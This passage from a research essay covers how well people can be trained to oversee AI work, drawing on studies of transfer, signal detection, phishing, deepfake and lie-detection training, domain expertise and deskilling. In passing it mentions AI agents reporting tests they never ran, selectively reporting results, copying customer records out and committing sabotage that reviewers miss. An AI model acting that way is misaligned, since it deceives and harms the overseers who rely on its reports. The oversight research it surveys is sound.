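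The new wording probably helped a lot. In an earlier experiment with similar questions, 53% of participants solved the reworded puzzle and 18% solved the original. An auditor can't count on an AI agent to word its report so helpfully, but her employer could add a question to the review form, such as "How did the agent choose the records it checked?" This would give her a hint every time, but only about faults somebody had already thought of.

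Variety in practice seems to help too. niplav quotes *Accelerated Expertise*, a 2014 book by Hoffman and colleagues about training people quickly, which recommends varying practice, mixing problem types, spacing out sessions and analysing errors explicitly. An auditor following this advice would alternate between migrations, access changes and software updates instead of finishing one type before starting the next.

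Error management training, which encourages learners to make mistakes, seems to carry over especially well. In Keith and Frese's meta-analysis, its advantage was 0.56 standard deviations on tests after the training, and 0.8 when people had to adapt what they had learned. Most training, by contrast, helps less as the new task becomes less like the old one. A likely reason for the difference is that people who have had to recover from mistakes understand how the software responds, as well as which buttons to press.

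However, many of these learners practised with software and then used what they had learned on related tasks, so the figures don't show that the method improves judgement in unrelated subjects. The method depends on clear feedback, so an employer using it to train auditors would need practice cases with known faults. The employer would also have to let the auditors approve bad work in a copy of the system where it could do no damage.

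### Which elements do oversight tasks share?

All these accounts predict some transfer to any task that shares elements with the training. Someone selling a general course for overseers could therefore accept them all and argue that oversight tasks share many elements. That argument is hard to refute because there is no agreed way to count shared elements in advance. If training does transfer, anyone can say afterwards that the two tasks must have shared an element.

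Some habits do seem useful in nearly every oversight job, such as checking a summary against the original record, starting from a comparison class, as the forecasting training taught, and asking how the evidence was selected. An AI research assistant that reports only the eight out of 200 patients who did well makes much the same selection mistake as the agent that checked only the oldest records. Overseers of the same AI model could also share knowledge of its usual failures, such as reporting tests it never ran, though that knowledge might go out of date with the next version.

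Recognising the fault itself is much less likely to transfer. A clause on page 71 of a lease, a faint bleed on a CT scan and a line of code that exports customer records look almost nothing alike. Thorndike and Woodworth's volunteers searched a printed page for letters in both training and the test, and it still mattered which letters they had practised. A course in the shared habits might get an auditor to open the right file without helping her see what is wrong with it.

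An employer could find out how much each part matters by training auditors on migrations with planted faults, then giving them and an untrained group three tests. The first would contain the same types of fault in new migrations, the second new types of fault in migrations, and the third errors of selection in medical reports. A gain on the first test alone would mean that auditors had learned to recognise particular faults. If they also improved on the medical reports, a general course would be easier to justify.

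## Does practice at spotting errors make people spot more of them?

An employer who doubts that a general course will help could have auditors practise the job itself, by checking work with known faults and then learning which ones they missed. People in other fields have tried similar training for decades, with baggage screeners, email users, news readers and people trying to detect lies. The results are mixed, and some apparent successes are misleading, because anyone can catch more faults by flagging more items, whether or not they are faulty.

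### A better auditor or a more suspicious one

Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well people tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and response bias, which is how readily they call any output faulty. Researchers can calculate both from the hit rate, which is the share of faulty outputs a person flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs they flag.

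sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who is only guessing has a d′ of 0. A positive c means a person is reluctant to flag things, and a negative c means they flag things readily.

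Suppose an auditor reviews 200 code changes, half of them faulty, before and after a training course. The table shows her results before the course and two ways they might change.

| | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| After a course that made her suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| After a course that made her discerning | 76% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.3 |

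A course that made a code auditor more suspicious looks better than it is if her employer counts only the faults she catches. She is no better than before at telling faulty code from sound code, and she now sends back twice as many good changes. Extra suspicion can be worthwhile when a missed fault does far more harm than a wasted check, but an employer can probably get it without a course by telling auditors to flag anything doubtful.

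Real reviewers can be about as sensitive as the auditor was before her course, but much more reluctant to object. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7.

### Baggage screeners and unfamiliar knives

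Airport screeners, much like auditors, search through mostly harmless items for a rare dangerous one. In 2004, Jason McCarley and colleagues had volunteers practise finding knives in X-ray images of luggage over several sessions. The volunteers' sensitivity and speed improved. Eye tracking showed that they had become better at recognising a knife once they looked at it, but not at looking in the right places. Recognition got worse when the researchers introduced knives of unfamiliar shapes.

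Airport security screeners practise with software that inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of ordinary bags. A 2008 study by Saskia Koller, Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues found that this training improved detection of both the threats in the training set and new threats that resembled them.

Both results fit Thorndike's idea of shared elements. Practice at spotting errors helps people spot them, and it helps with new items to the extent that they look like the old ones. An auditor who practised on 50 versions of the same data leak would probably get good at finding that leak. To prepare her for other faults, her employer would need to have her practise on a wide range of them.

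### Phishing tests at work

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks sees a page of advice on spotting phishing emails. This looks like ideal practice because it happens during real work and the feedback is immediate.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of this training at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The trial assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person about one imitation phishing email a month for eight months. In four of the groups, people who clicked saw some form of training page, while those in the control group saw only an error message.

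The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to how many people clicked on the vacation email: 31% of the control group did, as did between 30% and 32% of each trained group. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

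Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The trial is therefore strong evidence of what employers get from these programmes, but we can't infer much from it about what people would learn if they practised properly. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw one but didn't finish it. Those who completed it may already have been more careful, though employees who finished a page of plain text had no such advantage.

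The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those whose training was more than a year out of date. Employers that plan to meet the AI Act's training duties with a yearly online course should not assume it will help anyone catch a fault.

Phishing tests may even backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees over 17 rounds of tests. People who clicked in one round clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the advice page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

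The increase was larger when the next email used similar tricks, where near transfer should have helped most. Hydari and colleagues suggest that people became bolder because clicking had no consequences. The effect largely disappeared when the advice page appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious messages. But everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. Both phishing studies tracked only the imitation emails, so neither could have shown whether some employees became less likely to click because they had stopped trusting email in general.

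### Games about fake news

In the online game *Bad News*, players produce fake news using tricks such as stirring up emotion. The game is based on inoculation, the idea that exposure to a weak dose of manipulation builds resistance to the real thing. Early studies reported that players became better at recognising fake news.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these studies, which covered *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They plotted hit rates against false alarm rates at several levels of confidence, which separates sensitivity from bias without some of the assumptions behind d′. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve people's ability to tell them apart. Players became more likely to call any news item false, like the suspicious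 auditor in the table. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that rejecting true news can do more harm than believing false news, for example if people reject good evidence that a vaccine works.

The games teach manipulation techniques, so practice on actual examples might work better. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, had people sort true and fake headlines with feedback after each one, then tested them on new headlines. The people who had practiced did no better than those who had played *Bad News* or had no training. But Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024), in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, report that adding feedback exercises to inoculation games improves discernment. Feedback may help in some forms and not others. One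 possible reason for the failures is that few cues reliably distinguish fake headlines from true ones, so learning why one headline is false helps little in judging the next.

A newer experiment tried to teach cues that recur. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a language model to find persuasion strategies, such as appeals to authority or fear, in 214,646 fact-checked claims. They then gave 749 American adults one of four briefings or none. The fullest briefing explained the strategies, gave people three practice claims with feedback and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Each person then rated how believable they found 20 claims on a seven-point scale. An AI model had written all the false claims.

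Averaged over all the claims, the briefing did not significantly widen the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. It did raise the chance that a person would rate a true claim above a false one from 76% to 80%, which was barely significant. The widening came almost entirely from claims on topics people said they didn't know, where the gap grew by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 on familiar topics. Belief in true claims did not fall.

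This is encouraging for overseers, who increasingly have to judge work they don't fully understand. But people reported their own familiarity, and the estimate for unfamiliar claims is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80. The briefing also worked far better on GPT-4o-mini, whose gap between true and false claims widened by 1.29 points, over five times the average gain for people.

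### Learning to detect lies

Judges of AI debates have to decide when a persuasive speaker is deceiving them. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people without special aids correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training makes people slightly better at detecting lies. In 2016, Valerie Hauch and colleagues pooled 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group and found that training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy improved by 0.42 on lies and by only 0.06 on truths. Training that only made people more suspicious should have lowered their accuracy on truths, so some of the gain seems to be a real improvement in telling lies from truths. But when training taught people the signs of honesty, only their accuracy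 on truths improved, so the signs people learn to look for also affect their bias toward judging statements honest or deceptive.

Courses on what liars say worked better than courses on how they look or sound, and feedback alone helped little. That is good news for judges who read debates as text, but a sign of lying that helps them this year could disappear once AI debaters learn to avoid it.

### Training people on AI errors

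An employer could also teach overseers where a particular AI system tends to fail. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes building AI literacy this way, by having people experience AI failures as well as read about them. Few experiments have tested whether such training helps.

The most direct test had only 20 participants. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked them whether they would use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen participants became better at predicting when the model would be wrong, and the average gain was 0.88 standard deviations.

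That is a large effect, but there was no control group, and people may have done better the second time partly because they had already thought about the questions. The gains were also very uneven:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
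| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit the question. Like Gick and Holyoak's students, they knew a pattern but misjudged where it applied.

Predicting that a model will fail is also different from finding the fault in its answer. In an earlier experiment, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions, but they didn't answer more questions correctly with the model's help. Someone who rightly distrusts an answer about anatomy may still not know the correct one.

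Finding suitable trainees was also difficult. Stringham and colleagues first tried six people from Prolific, the platform that supplied the raters in Shi and colleagues' experiment, and felt confident that only two of them had understood the task. They then recruited doctoral students and their friends, so the results may be better than an employer would get from ordinary raters.

Telling people where an AI system tends to fail still seems more useful than warning them that it can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice false information from AI systems. General warnings had weak and inconsistent effects. Specific descriptions worked better, and in one set of experiments they improved error detection in three areas of work. Blanchard and colleagues consider this evidence promising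 but limited.

Just seeing errors may change people's bias more than their sensitivity. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. People could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. Participants did not have to find faulty diagrams, so the experiment can't show whether their sensitivity changed, but it does show how easily examples of failure make people more cautious in general.

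There is little research on how feedback affects people working with AI, though feedback is essential to learning according to most theories. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten of the studies, and none compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

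Berger and colleagues compared how well a person and an AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone. In studies that provided AI explanations without feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. In studies that provided both, the pair did better by 0.30, though that estimate is compatible with no benefit. The two groups of studies also differed in other ways, so these results are a good reason to run the missing experiment but only weak evidence of how it would turn out.

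### How quickly the training goes out of date

Training on AI failures can stop helping because people forget it or because the AI changes. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people's scores on security quizzes returned to their old level within four or five months, and another in which the benefit was gone after one month. Trattner (2026) notes in *Verification Learning Theory* that the effects of training against misinformation usually fade within weeks or months, but that rules for judging medical claims, taught in schools or by podcast, still helped a year later.

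Changes in the model may be the bigger problem. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, then looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model, had only one, which accounted for 11% of its errors. If an overseer had memorised warnings about GPT-3.5's five weak skills, at least four of them would not have met the same threshold for GPT-4o. She might well have kept distrusting correct answers while missing the newer model's errors, which were spread thinly over many skills.

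Stringham and colleagues tested their trainees only on GPT-3.5 and on questions they had already seen, so whether such training carries over to new subjects or a newer model remains unknown. An employer could find out by training auditors on one model's faults and testing them on its successor's, with an untrained group for comparison. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that lists of known failures need revising with each release.

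### Why people miss rare faults

Most practice sets contain many faults, but real work may contain hardly any. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same group suggested that people could still recognise rare tools about as well, but were much more reluctant to report one.

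Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images as a separate set, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%.

This reluctance is partly reasonable. Suppose only ten of every 1,000 code changes are faulty, and an auditor performs as she did before her course. She will miss four faults and flag 198 sound changes, making 202 mistakes. If she approved everything without reading it, she would make only ten. Approving everything is still a terrible policy if one of those ten changes copies customer records to an outside address, but she learns from daily experience that objecting is nearly always wrong.

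Trattner offers a simple model of how a warning wears off. A person's belief in an assistant's reliability is a weighted average of what they were told and what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + answers that proved right) ÷ (k + answers seen)

Here k is the number of observed answers that the original statement counts for. Suppose an employer tells an auditor that an agent is right 80% of the time, and she gives this the weight of 20 answers (k = 20). If the agent's next 80 answers are all correct, her estimate rises to (16 + 80) ÷ 100, or 96%. If her employer plants errors in 16 of those 80 answers and reveals them afterwards, her estimate stays at 80%. In Trattner's theory, people check less as their estimate rises. He presents no new data, but cites a 2008 experiment in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more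 than people who had only heard about them.

Airports already plant faults in real work by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags and telling screeners immediately whether they caught one. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. The practice worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so it also increased false alarms. This change in bias is useful here because it offsets people's reluctance to report rare targets.

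Planted faults would give an AI auditor feedback and let her employer measure her hit rate, though measuring it takes a fair number of faults. If she catches 30 out of 50, her true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. As with the unfamiliar knives, she might do much worse on a kind of sabotage that nobody had thought to plant.

AI companies seem to have little data of this kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that automated monitors now do most of the reviewing of AI agents' research work, and that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It proposes a scored test of how well the human reviewers detect problems, because they must cope if the monitors fail, and reports that no company has yet published one.

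## Do domain experts catch AI errors that others miss, and do they keep that skill?

A reviewer who has trained on planted faults may still miss faults that the trainers didn't anticipate. An employer could instead hire someone with domain expertise, meaning knowledge and practised skill in one subject. Experts know things that outsiders can't find out quickly. But AI models can now provide much of the same knowledge, and experts who hand their work to a machine may gradually get worse at it.

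### What outsiders can't look up

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original results. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions the experts later judged flawed. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

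The outsiders also had scientific training, but in a different science. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman says the questions generally depend on difficult concepts and on working knowledge that people rarely write down, which would explain why searching the web helped so little. He wanted such questions for testing debate because even a careful judge with plenty of time would have to rely on the debaters.

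GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 39%, so experts were well placed to mark its answers. Models have since overtaken them. On 1 September 2026, the top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) was 95.45%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI no longer tests new models on these questions because scores can hardly rise further. Vals AI's scores cover a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, so they aren't exactly comparable with the experts' 65%.

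If an expert gets 74 out of 100 such questions right and a model gets 95, she can be right on at most five questions that the model gets wrong, and the model must be right on at least 21 that she gets wrong. She may be the only person who can catch those five errors, but she will usually be wrong when she disagrees with the model.

### Tutors and online workers with the same AI adviser

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judged whether to accept an AI system's answer, which is a different task from answering exam questions. Participants read short messages in which a tutor praised a student, and they decided whether the praise was effective. Effective praise might credit the student's effort, for example, instead of just saying "good job". Most of the messages came with a verdict from GPT-4, and the researchers chose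 the messages so that GPT-4 was right on 16 out of every 20.

Each person judged 20 messages in each of five conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's verdict alone, the verdict with a written reason, the verdict with key phrases highlighted, and the verdict with both. Over-reliance is the share of GPT-4's wrong verdicts where the person was also wrong, and under-reliance is the share of its correct verdicts where the person was wrong.

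| AI help | Over-reliance, tutors | Over-reliance, online workers | Under-reliance, tutors | Under-reliance, online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and reason | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| All three | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

People got more than half of the AI's difficult messages wrong even when they saw no verdict, so the figures in the first row don't reflect reliance on the AI. Showing the verdict alone raised the tutors' error rate on these messages by 14 percentage points and the online workers' by 22. The tutors were better at resisting bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice, which hurt their accuracy more because most of the advice was good. Across all five conditions, the tutors were right 71% of the time and the online workers 75%, and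 neither group matched the AI's 80% in any condition.

Whether the tutors' scepticism pays depends on how good the AI is:

accuracy = a × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance)

Here a is the share of verdicts that are correct. With the figures for the verdict alone, tutors and online workers would do equally well if a were about 0.57. Assuming that nobody changed their behaviour, the tutors would therefore have done better only with an AI system that was wrong more than 43% of the time.

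However, without AI help, the tutors did no better than the online workers. Their average age was 22, and both groups had just taken the same short lesson on effective praise. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who think of themselves as experts than about people who know more. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where experts tended to discount even superior advice and novices tended to follow poor advice. In one of those studies, professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which hurt their accuracy.

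### Why people with a chatbot did better than either alone

People and AI can both make many mistakes and still do well together if they err on different items, which researchers call complementarity. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and influential demonstration, using a design called sandwiching that Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the researchers check their results against the experts' answers.

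One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and gave participants five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with a chatbot's help and 100 without it.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
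| Model alone, plain question | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants questioned the chatbot sensibly. They asked for individual facts before asking the whole question, reset the conversation to see whether the answer changed, and learned to distrust its arithmetic. For the stories, they asked it for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. They could learn which methods worked because they saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers rarely do.

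The table covers only four of the five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person who scored 84% on MMLU without help and another who scored 89% on QuALITY, because the experiment requires participants who are less capable than the model at the task. They couldn't entirely rule out cheating, but thought the first person was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. If so, one well-informed person working alone did better on MMLU than the other four did with a chatbot.

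Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and doubted that questioning the chatbot explained the success on MMLU. People who sent it more than one message were less likely to get the answer right. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a second set of data from the same team showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. *Confirmation bias* suggests that people may have used a much simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

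A rough calculation shows that this strategy could have been enough. With four options per question, people would score 57% alone if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they kept the answers they knew and used the model's plain answer for the rest, they would be right on 43% + 0.57 × 57%, or about 76%, close to the actual 75%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the actual 77%. Participants there could check the model's claims against the story, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on that task.

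The calculation favors the simple strategy because it assumes that people can tell what they know from what they are guessing, and that the model does equally well on the questions they can't answer. People may also have sent more messages because a question was hard, in which case the messages did no harm. Recchia and colleagues conclude only that people's own knowledge "likely contributed" to the result, and don't estimate how much.

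If knowledge did contribute, the benefit will shrink as models learn more. On the same assumptions:

gain over the model alone = k × (1 − m)

Here k is the share of answers the person knows and m is the model's accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Gain if the person knows 43% | Gain if the person knows 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 18 points | 34 points |
| 75% | 11 points | 20 points |
| 90% | 4 points | 8 points |
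| 95% | 2 points | 4 points |

An expert adds nearly twice as much as the ordinary participant at every level, so expertise still helps. The real gains are probably smaller, because a model that has mastered the textbooks tends to fail on questions that most people can't answer either. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, on subjects their participants knew little about, people with AI help did no better than the model alone.

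### Errors that experts accept

Real experts also accept wrong answers from AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes but also replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones.

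In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and the tool then gave a wrong one. When the doctor thought that none of the sources supported the tool, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the tool, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, apparent support for a wrong answer often persuaded these doctors, even though the evidence was in their own field.

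Experts who distrust an AI system may still use it poorly. In *EduPanel*, specialists checking assessments of teaching videos could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when its assessment contained a planted error, so they were no more likely to reconsider when the AI was right. They caught 51% of false positives and 40% of omissions.

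Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that experts are especially likely to over-rely on AI just outside their speciality. Their example is an experienced software developer who uses an AI agent to write code in a new programming language. A complete beginner might ask for help, but the developer can follow most of the code and may feel competent to approve it without knowing the mistakes typical of that language.

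An agent's work often crosses several subjects, so assigning each piece to the right specialist won't always be enough. A report on a new medical device might involve surgery, statistics, software, patent law and safety regulation. If a company's reviewers cover 80% of the relevant subjects and each report draws on five, they will fully cover only about a third of the reports (0.8⁵ = 0.33). This assumes that gaps in coverage fall at random, which isn't exactly true, but even a large team will regularly receive work that nobody on it fully understands.

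Some questions may have no experts who can reliably answer them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* contrasts "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, with "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe to release is a fuzzy question, because the experiments measure only stand-ins for how the model will behave. Even when experts agree on such a question, they can be wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until better experiments and a new theory eventually proved them wrong. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but a company that wrongly releases a dangerous model may not.

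The paper also predicts that AI agents will make mistakes that human researchers wouldn't. For example, an agent might build a test of whether another model is scheming and put the word "scheming" in the file name, where the tested model could read it. Even an experienced reviewer might not think to check the file name.

### Do doctors get worse after working with AI?

Deskilling is the loss of a person's skill after a machine has taken over the work. The best-known evidence of it in medical AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

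In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without this software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

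The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the software may not have caused it. The researchers didn't assign doctors or periods at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would have fallen without any doctor getting worse, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention without the software to prompt them.

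A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

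| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' apparent learning almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors. Without that adjustment, the group seemed to keep more than half of its gain after the software was removed. But three of these doctors, who had all found growths less often than the group average at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so doctors with higher detection rates counted for more at the end.

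For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a final rate between about 23% and 31%. That range just excludes a drop as large as the Polish one, but it includes a drop of 4 or 5 points. The software hadn't helped these doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using it altogether in the last phase, while the Polish doctors worked without it at a time when their clinics routinely used it.

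*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about beginners. In this retrospective study of six doctors, those who had trained with the software later got better results than those who had trained conventionally. With only six people, one or two talented doctors could produce that difference. The colonoscopy research as a whole gives employers a reason to keep measuring how well their experts perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI usually makes them worse.

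### Does overseeing AI weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a much broader claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called the problem an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, but they still have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. Someone who approves an agent's code all day has fewer reasons to look for evidence, consider alternatives or work out a solution. A newcomer may never learn to do these things.

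They also describe how the damage could spread to the AI system. A tired overseer approves plans that sound fluent and are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes and train on them, the next model will produce more such plans, which are harder to examine critically.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving faster than research on their users. This is a good argument that overseeing agents is difficult, but it doesn't show that the work does lasting harm to the people who do it.

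The evidence that using AI does lasting harm to people's skills is limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot, which showed less connectivity between brain regions. But writing with a chatbot is an easier task, so the recordings don't show that people have lost the ability to write without one. They also cite developers' accounts of feeling distant from code that an agent wrote. Those developers may be bored, in which case a break could help, or they may not know that particular code, in which case an afternoon spent reading it could help. An engineer who hasn't written code for two years needs practice instead.

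Bainbridge's argument is still plausible, because skills generally fade without use. It may apply more strongly to overseers of AI agents than to the doctors in the colonoscopy studies, who still handled the camera and watched the screen themselves. An auditor who only reads an agent's summaries has given up much more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. That would help preserve an expert's skill, and an employer could use these sessions to measure whether it is declining.

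### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts may also learn from a machine that is better than they are. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a study in which they tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games.

They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives. To test whether a pattern could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated the pattern. They kept the pattern if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions. They also discarded patterns that were too similar to those in human games.

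Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, and tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final set than in the first. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to this type of puzzle or from easier positions in the final set.

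If the improvement was real, it was near transfer. The grandmasters learned from chess positions, and the researchers tested them on others with the same ideas and format. The players could probably learn from so few examples because they already knew tens of thousands of chess patterns, and a beginner looking at the same solutions might have learned nothing. The experiment is encouraging for an expert who wants to learn more about her own field from an AI system, but it gives no reason to expect her to get better at judging the system's work in another field.

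The researchers gave the grandmasters credit for agreeing with AlphaZero, which is a fair measure in chess because the program is far stronger than any human and almost always has the better move. But an auditor who learned to agree with an AI agent would approve its mistakes along with its good work. An employer who wanted auditors to learn from an agent this way would need to test them on cases where the agent is wrong, using correct answers from another source.

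## Which parts of oversight can tools take over?

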